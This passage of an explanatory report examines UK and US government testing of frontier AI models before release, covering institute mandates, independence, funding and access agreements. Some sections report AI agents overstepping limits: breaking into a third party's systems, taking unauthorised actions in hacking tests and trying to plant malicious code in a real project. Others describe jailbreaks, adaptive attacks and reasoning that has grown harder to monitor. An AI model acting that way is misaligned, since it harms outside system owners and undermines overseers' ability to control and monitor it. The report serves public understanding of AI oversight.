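# Government Testing of AI Models Before Release: The UK AI Security Institute and the US Institute at NIST

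## What testing before release involves, and how two governments came to do it

Since 2023 Britain and the United States have each run a government body that tests the most capable AI models. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, now on its third name, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both institutes do pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the public can use it. They work by agreement with the developers, and neither licenses models.

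The two institutes test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Only a few companies, known in the field as labs, build them. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### One model on its way to the public

OpenAI released the frontier model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. While Astra was still in training, other OpenAI agents broke into a third party's systems during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to tighten isolation and monitoring.

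OpenAI also had to establish how dangerous the new model was. It used its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to the precautions OpenAI will take. The framework's top level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

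An outside tester can start once the lab has a usable checkpoint (a saved state of the model), and can test again when the safeguards are ready and after release. What the tester can learn depends on what the lab provides. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received an ordinary checkpoint of Astra before release, one without the biological safeguards, and two configurations with safeguards on. Irregular, an outside firm, tested Astra's hacking ability. A government institute can test at the same stages and needs the same access, along with enough time and, ideally, information about how the lab trained the model and what the lab found in its own tests.

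Testing before release also needs the lab's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had been able to test the model's predecessor.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, built the safeguards and made the decision to release Astra, after concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Outside testers can persuade a lab to change its plans, but they normally can't veto a release. Labs sometimes decide against general release themselves. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work because of the model's large jump in capabilities. OpenAI released Astra in stages. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations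 got it first and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a still smaller group of testers.

The model came with a system card, the report in which a lab describes a model's abilities, its risks and the tests behind those judgements. A card can include findings that are unwelcome to the lab. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), the release-day summary of the Astra card, that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But the lab also controls the card's contents, and OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, once to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Outsiders mostly have to take the figures on trust, which is why Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews how transparent and verifiable several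 labs' cards are, rather than the models themselves.

### What the testers measure

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually on a task that could help someone cause harm. In AISI's test The Last Ones, a model must break into a simulated company network through 32 successive steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and only Mythos Preview had done so before. Even that success rate could be useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-defended company than against a poorly defended one.

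Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. OpenAI trains its model to refuse such requests, runs separate classifiers to detect misuse, and later searches its records for accounts that misused the model. A lab can remove some of these safeguards without building a new model. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, released to a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

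A jailbreak is a technique for getting past safeguards, often just a cleverly worded prompt. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to an attacker. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of safeguards still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

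A model that is very likely to refuse any single dangerous prompt can still offer poor protection against someone who keeps trying. In another of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker reads the model's answers and adapts, and the model passes only if it gives no dangerous help in any of *n* attempts. If, for illustration, each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 would work would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

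Safeguards also interfere with capability tests, because a refusal is scored the same as an inability to answer. OpenAI gave Astra 156 questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI's threshold, set by strong human experts, was 36.4%. The adjustment is rough, since the refused questions may well differ from the rest.

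The better remedy is a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with some or all safeguards removed so that testers can see its underlying abilities. OpenAI calls its copies "helpful-only". SecureBio tested a helpful-only copy of Astra, which reached 83% of the published performance when reproducing biological AI models from scientific papers, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But such a copy does not always score higher than the ordinary model. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only copy 0.35, so a careful tester will want to test both.

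### Why governments wanted their own tests

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave two reasons why governments should be involved in this testing, though it could in principle happen without them. First, he said the only organisations testing the safety of AI were the ones building it, which were also racing one another to build the best models quickest, and they should not be "marking their own homework". Second, he said "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security".

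The first argument supports testing by someone independent of the lab, which could be a nonprofit or a private firm, at least if the lab is not its main customer. The second supports testing by the state in particular, because governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, including which steps tend to defeat people who try to build a weapon. A lab's staff can question their model about a dangerous pathogen at length and still may not recognise the one answer that supplies a missing step.

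How much of that knowledge reaches the testers depends on how a government organises its testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American institute's task is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. So in the US, the strongest argument for government testing depends heavily on agencies outside the institute.

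Sunak also had a more political reason for testing. He did not want to rush into regulation, and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Testing offered a way to learn about AI before legislating. Some labs welcomed the idea. In a statement accompanying the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called government capacity to measure models "critical" to managing their risks.

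### From voluntary commitments to Bletchley

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained the first promises of testing, as part of voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September. The companies promised to have their systems tested before release, both internally and externally, and "in part by independent experts". They also promised to share information on risks with governments, but not to let a government do the testing.

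Britain, meanwhile, was building a team that could test models. The Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had £100 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it recruited an advisory board of national security and machine learning specialists in its first 11 weeks. In October Sunak said that labs had already given Britain privileged access to their models. The Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute. Its first task, set by the government, was to set up ways of testing the powerful models expected in 2024 before they launched.

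The two efforts came together at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies backed a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, which Sunak had invited to the summit, is not listed among the backers.

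The agreement was less clear than the speeches suggested. The UK government's summary of the summit said that a number of countries and the companies had signed up to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement itself used weaker language. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place, and the participants accepted that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to wait for the results. The statement also gave each government a role for models developed in its own country, which for most of the companies listed meant the United States, so Britain's part in testing American models would depend on cooperation.

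UKTN (2023), a technology news site, said at the time that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. Bracknell News reported that it was voluntary for the time being and that Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be needed later. The opposition Labour Party said that, if elected, it would make independent testing before release compulsory.

At Bletchley, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said a US AI Safety Institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one. The US institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI of that autumn. In August 2024 it signed its first access agreements, in which a lab agrees to let an institute test its models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

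Both institutes changed their names under later governments. AISI changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Its present name came after a September 2026 order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The name was in use by the time FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

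In 2026 the White House also became more directly involved. Executive Order 14409 created a class of "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). A voluntary testing framework followed, which was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Next came a voluntary pact with company heads (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). According to the same story, the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

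| Date | Turning point |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join; Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce publishes its first progress report |
| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on testing; Britain launches the AI Safety Institute (AISI); the US AI Safety Institute takes shape at NIST |
| February 2024 | AISI reports that it has begun pre-deployment testing |
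| April 2024 | The two institutes agree to test models jointly |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign access agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| November–December 2024 | The institutes publish joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
| February 2025 | AISI becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
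| 2026 | Executive Order 14409 creates the class of covered frontier models |
| August 2026 | The White House completes its voluntary testing framework |
| September 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without prior AISI testing; the White House announces a voluntary safety pact |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| November 2026 | The Associated Press reports on CAISSI's informal line to the White House |
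| December 2026 | CAISSI is taking public comments on draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, according to NIST |

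## Giving an institute its mandate, staff and independence

No law specifically establishes AISI or CAISI. A British ministry created AISI with a policy paper, and an American commerce secretary set CAISI's current tasks. Both governments could therefore start in 2023 without waiting for a bill to pass. But a later government can also change an institute's name, tasks or superiors without the legislature's approval, as has happened in both countries.

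| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Founding document | Policy paper presented to Parliament, November 2023 | No single charter: NIST unit that followed Executive Order 14110 of October 2023; current tasks date from June 2025 |
| Parent department | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Department of Commerce, through NIST; informal line to the White House reported in November 2026 |
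| Legal powers over labs | None | None |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year (November 2026, worked out from the American figure) | $10 million a year (November 2026) |
| Staff | Roughly 100 employees (May 2026) | Six technical teams (April 2026) |
| Risk areas | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, crime, manipulation of people, loss of control | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons; also flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models |
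| Who can dismiss the head | No rule in the founding paper | In practice the Commerce Department and the White House (April 2026) |

### Britain's research body

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and help governments, companies and researchers share information.

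DSIT also set limits on the institute's role. The institute "is not a regulator", does not decide what the government regulates, and has no responsibility for whether a lab releases a model. It also does not declare any system "safe", because, according to DSIT, evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do and may fail to show that safeguards work. A year later, the AI Safety Institute likewise wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

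There is a good argument for this restraint. Testers who get a model to plan a working cyberattack have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be incapable or they may have used the wrong prompts. To certify a model, an institute would have to rule out the second explanation, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A certificate would also give the lab something to advertise and leave the government sharing the blame if the model later did harm. Without one, however, the public gets no simple verdict.

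The paper named four areas for early testing: misuse (for example in hacking or weapons), harm to society (including bias and effects on democracy), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control (when people can no longer effectively constrain an AI system).

The institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). As part of the change, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which was to work with the Home Office, according to a government statement published by UK Parliament. It also gained partnerships with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and was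 to build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

The institute dropped work on "bias or freedom of speech", The Independent reported. But Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that the focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). That may well be true of the staff's daily work, but the founding paper listed bias among the things to test.

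Critics objected to both parts of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now, an American research institute, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses, which become more dangerous when armed forces rely on them.

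Still, the remit narrowed less than the new name suggests. The institute kept loss of control in its remit, and the government's statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. It also kept some work on AI's effects on society. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists the manipulation of human behaviour among the institute's main subjects and mentions its 2025 study of how chatbots can sway people's political opinions.

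In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026)). The reorganisation also made the Cabinet Office responsible for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. It created an AI Taskforce, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, to pursue the growth that AI could bring. The senior official Ollie Ilott leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). AISI's warnings can now reach the prime minister more directly, but its parent department now has a stake in the technology's success.

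In late November, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is an encouraging early sign of AISI's independence, since a government that wanted only good news about AI would probably not have let its own staff publish the letter. But the letter did not embarrass Burnham, who was making a similar case and seeking a G20 agreement in 2027. A finding that conflicted with the government's plans would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

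The founding paper does not protect the people who would have to report such a finding. It provided for a chair and a chief executive, but set no fixed term for either and no rule on who may dismiss them. The roles of adviser and tester have also overlapped. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung could bring test results straight to the prime minister, but was also partly responsible for the policies that those results might call into question. Leung then stepped back for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

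### The American institute's three mandates

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the policy basis for the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's task was to develop tests and guidelines that would, in NIST's words, "accelerate safe AI innovation". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute remained a unit of NIST.

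In June 2025, Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research, help companies write voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers.

NIST still lists other tasks for the institute that go well beyond testing American models. The institute assesses foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. It looks for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in the models of rival countries. It also represents American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

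That last task is in tension with the rest, because the same small institute now tests American labs' models and helps to defend those labs against foreign rules. A published finding that an American model was dangerous could be a foreign regulator's best argument. Under the list, the institute must also concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of control, though the wording is broad enough to include it.

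Testing before release continued. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Later events mostly support this. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But the institute had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with labs to fit Lutnick's instructions, so the new mandate affected the terms of testing as well as the institute's name.

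The change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 looks more superficial. The tasks on NIST's site closely match those SSTI summarised in 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI". The institute's leadership changed much more that year.

### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Burns left after four days. The administration forced Burns out over ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised Burns had worked at Anthropic.

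The Commerce Department gave a milder account, saying that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Both accounts could be true, since an unfinished hiring process doesn't explain why the department changed its mind.

A tester's ties to a company under test are a reasonable concern. Britain faced the same problem with Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, who sold the stake after joining the institute. The sale dealt with his financial interest and let the institute keep his expertise. A government that rejects every candidate who has worked for a lab loses many of the people who know how frontier models work. AISI employs former staff of OpenAI and Google.

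Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson told the Daily Signal that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had become the institute's acting director (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). Fall's departure left the institute without a permanent head while Washington was rethinking how to oversee frontier models (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). An acting head who also runs all of NIST has less time to argue for the institute's budget or its access to models.

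By then the institute was already losing influence. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reported that it had played little part in some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. In about April, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the head of science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

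On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, an informal reporting line to the White House, in a story carried by ABC News. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two stories differ on the details, but both report that control was moving from the Commerce Department to the White House.

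Supporters of a closer tie argue that it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because an institute that the president's staff ignore can't do much about a dangerous model. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry.

An informal line to the White House makes this fear harder to settle. A formal transfer would create a written chain of command, and Congress could ask who sees results first and who may change them. With an informal line, staff may not know whether a suggestion from the White House is an order. They may also start leaving things out without anyone asking them to.

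### Money and people

Comparisons between the two budgets can mislead. The New York Times compared £360 million (about $480 million) of British government backing with about $10 million for the American institute, but the American figure is for one year and the British one appears to cover several. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. At that rate £360 million would last about six years. The gap is still very large, and it matters more because most of the leading labs are American.

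A budget of $10 million would pay for roughly 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office, and would leave nothing for computing. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, a secondary source, lists six technical teams in April 2026, covering subjects such as hacking, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents. Dividing 40 people among them would give each team fewer than seven. The wiki also lists 17 tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gave the institute.

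Evaluators from across the government may join the institute's tests, and it runs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies give regular feedback. The institute therefore has access to more expertise than its budget suggests. But these experts have other employers and deadlines, and a lab about to release a model may not wait for them.

AISI pays much less than AI companies do. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages in the industry. Some described the job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests that many will leave after a few years, perhaps for a lab whose models they have tested. Such short stays do bring in people with recent experience of frontier models. The institute's funding is not fully secure either, because DSIT promised annual funding for the rest of the decade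 only if the institute could show that it still needed it.

### Where to put a testing body

The United States put its institute in NIST, a standards body with more than 120 years of experience in measurement. NIST does not punish companies, so a lab can show it an unfinished model without handing evidence to a regulator. The methods NIST develops can also later become standards for everyone. The weakness of this arrangement is that NIST can measure a danger well and still have no say in what the government does about it.

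A ministry, or the centre of government where AISI now sits, has the opposite strengths. Its testers can reach a minister quickly. But ministers need to win elections, and most currently want economic growth from AI.

A third option is a security agency, which already has cleared staff, secure computers and secret knowledge about weapons and hacking, the areas where the case for government testing is strongest. However, such agencies publish little, so outsiders could not check their work. They may also want to keep a newly discovered security flaw secret for their own use, when having it fixed would be safer.

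Both countries have tried to get this expertise without putting their intelligence agencies in charge of testing. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and CAISI's agreements with labs allow testing in classified settings. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as each institute controls its own conclusions.

The other big choice is between a research body and a regulator. A research body can change its tests as fast as the models change, and labs have less reason to hide problems from it. A regulator can demand access and, if the law allows, stop a release. But it needs rules that will stand up in court, and those are hard to write while the tests are still experimental. The Associated Press compared AI testing to car testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars into walls, then publishes the results and sets safety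 standards. But researchers do not yet have the broad agreement about what AI tests measure that engineers have about crash tests.

But depending on the labs' goodwill also threatens a research body's independence, because a company that dislikes AISI's findings can stop sharing its models. Legal powers would help against pressure from labs but would do little against pressure from the government. To resist government pressure, the institute would need a right to publish, and its head would need a fixed term and published grounds for dismissal. A legislature could grant all of this without creating a regulator. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft that would at least establish the American centre in law.

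### How trouble would show

Outsiders can see signs that an institute has lost its independence even when they can't see the pressure on it. The government might remove a director for reasons unrelated to competence. Reports might stop without explanation, or stop for domestic models while continuing for foreign ones. The American institute has already lost one director in this way, if the press accounts of Burns's removal are right. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the institute's reports on certain systems had stopped, while NIST's site still carries CAISSI's draft guidance and material on Chinese models. These events don't prove that anyone has altered a finding, but they give outsiders good reason to ask who decides what the institute tests and publishes.

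Too few staff are harder to spot, because testers who are short of time try fewer approaches, so the model scores lower and seems safer. DSIT's founding paper used the term "evaluation-capability gap" for cases where testers underestimate what a system can do. Readers can't detect this from the score alone, so they need to know how many people worked on the test, for how long, and how many attempts they gave the model. It also helps to know which planned tests the testers skipped, and whether they ran the rest themselves or relied on the lab's results.

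## Writing the access agreement

Neither institute can legally require a lab to give it access to a model, so each depends on an access agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding. The lab and the institute use the agreement to settle questions that would be hard to resolve in the week before a launch, such as which models the testers get, which safeguards the lab will switch off and what anyone may publish afterwards.

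No full text of a testing agreement appears to be public in either country. Outsiders know the terms from press releases, a few broader memoranda that the British government has published, and labs' descriptions of what they handed over.

### The American agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, covering "major new models" before and after release. NIST also planned joint research with the labs on measuring and reducing risks, and said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

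Those terms have since changed. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. These included the two original agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said "reflect updated MOUs". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* interpreted NIST's statement as referring to a renegotiated deal with the other three companies.

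NIST has not published the changes, but its two announcements differ in emphasis. The 2024 announcement was about "AI safety research, testing and evaluation", while the 2026 one was about "national security testing". The later announcement also mentions "the state of international AI competition" and leaves out the British institute. These differences may not reflect changes in the agreement itself, since a new administration can rewrite a press release far more freely than the agreement behind it. However, testing in classified settings is a concrete term, and the 2024 announcement has nothing like it.

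### The British memoranda

In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the "full details" of Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on the government's website. The three memoranda published there contain almost no terms for testing.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about public services, science and start-ups. On testing, the two sides agreed only to continue their research through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still, since cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) contains a promise about models. Google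 DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", although "priority" could mean before the public gets access or only before other researchers do.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They also leave any binding agreements unaffected, so separate contracts may exist. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes, so AISI very probably has a testing agreement with Anthropic that neither side has published. Google DeepMind may also have a second document. On the day its memorandum appeared, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described a memorandum "focused on foundational security and safety research", but the published text also covers school lessons and automated laboratories.

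Microsoft joined in May 2026, when its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both institutes. Its work with AISI covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* confirms this scope. Microsoft did not say when AISI would get its models.

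The published memoranda also combine testing with commercial plans. Under the same memorandum that gives AISI priority access, Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments and is to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer. A minister who wants those things has a reason to avoid quarrelling over a bad test result. The memorandum does provide that taking part will neither help nor harm Google when the government buys technology. This provision protects Google's competitors, but it does little to help a tester whose minister wants to keep the company happy.

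### Attempts to see the texts

People have used freedom of information laws to learn more, with little success so far. The answer to a British request about the OpenAI memorandum covered activity under it but not its terms. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that DSIT had run no trials under the memorandum in seven months. Those would have been trials of AI in public services, so the answer doesn't cover AISI's tests, but it shows that a signed memorandum can lead to little activity.

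The main American effort concerns the White House's voluntary framework for covered frontier models, which is separate from NIST's agreements. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit over the framework's text, the companies taking part and its legal basis. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model early.

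The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. But according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), by the organisation's lawyer, the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. To withhold the messages, the government also cited confidential commercial information, and a request for NIST's own agreements would probably meet the same objection.

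Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Their case seems strong, because a blank agreement would not reveal any model's weaknesses, and the government could redact details of how it protects the test site. Publication would also show smaller labs what they would be agreeing to.

### What each clause has to settle

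| Clause | Public | Inferred from practice | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models" (US, 2024); "frontier models" (UK and Google DeepMind) | CAISI has tested models that labs had not released | Whether small upgrades and internal models count |
| Access before and after release | Both (US) | Labs give access at several stages of development | The minimum time for testing |
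| Versions supplied | No fixed list | Labs supply early safeguards as well as finished ones | Whether the lab must report later changes to a model |
| Reduced safeguards | Labs "frequently" supply such versions (US) | Both institutes have received them | Whether an institute can insist |
| Technical information | An exchange on capabilities and risks (UK and Google DeepMind) | Safeguard designs, known flaws, filter scores | Access to weights, training data and the lab's own test results |
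| Confidentiality | Compliance with data protection law (UK and Google DeepMind) | The parties keep the agreements themselves private | What testers may tell ministers or legislators |
| Intellectual property | Nothing on testing | Google DeepMind and AISI plan joint papers | Who controls test questions and newly found attacks |
| Security of the test site | Agreements allow classified testing (US) | AISI has run hacking tests with internet access | Who is responsible for an accident |
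| Other agencies | Evaluators from across government may take part (US) | The two institutes have shared results | Whether a lab can exclude an agency |
| Feedback to the lab | Planned from the start (US, 2024) | Weekly or even daily contact | Whether the lab must respond |
| Publication | Joint research reports (UK and Google DeepMind) | Labs and institutes coordinate announcements | Whether a lab can delay or block a report |
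| Exit | 36-month term (UK and Google DeepMind) | A lab can skip a release | Notice periods and the return of models |

In the first row, the definition of "major" can decide whether a test happens at all, because labs release upgrades so often. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, only selected American organisations could use the model. That restriction can't fully explain the decision, because AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar one, as eWeek pointed out. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had promised AISI access to the new model. A clearer clause would define coverage by measured ability, for instance by including any model that beats its predecessor by an agreed margin, whatever its version number.

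The test site has to be secure against theft, since a frontier model is worth a great deal and a copy without safeguards is worth even more to a criminal. According to Mitchell, the White House framework deals with this through high-security storage, limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses a model. The site also has to prevent the model itself from doing damage. In AISI's hacking tests in summer 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the lab's hacking safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests afterwards. An agreement therefore needs to settle who may connect a model to the internet, who watches it, and who warns the owner of any system it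 attacks.

Classified testing lets testers ask about weapons without revealing what the government knows. But the lab engineers who would have to fix the model may lack the clearance to read the results. The agreement should specify who writes the unclassified version of a finding and how soon the lab gets it.

Intellectual property raises a similar difficulty. If testers send their questions to a model on the lab's servers, the lab may be able to read them. Training on those questions, even by accident, would raise the next model's score without making the model more capable in general. The agreement could address this by prohibiting training on test material. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House framework is supposed to cover intellectual property, insider risk and nondisclosure. Nobody has published comparable terms for either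 institute.

### Who else sees the model

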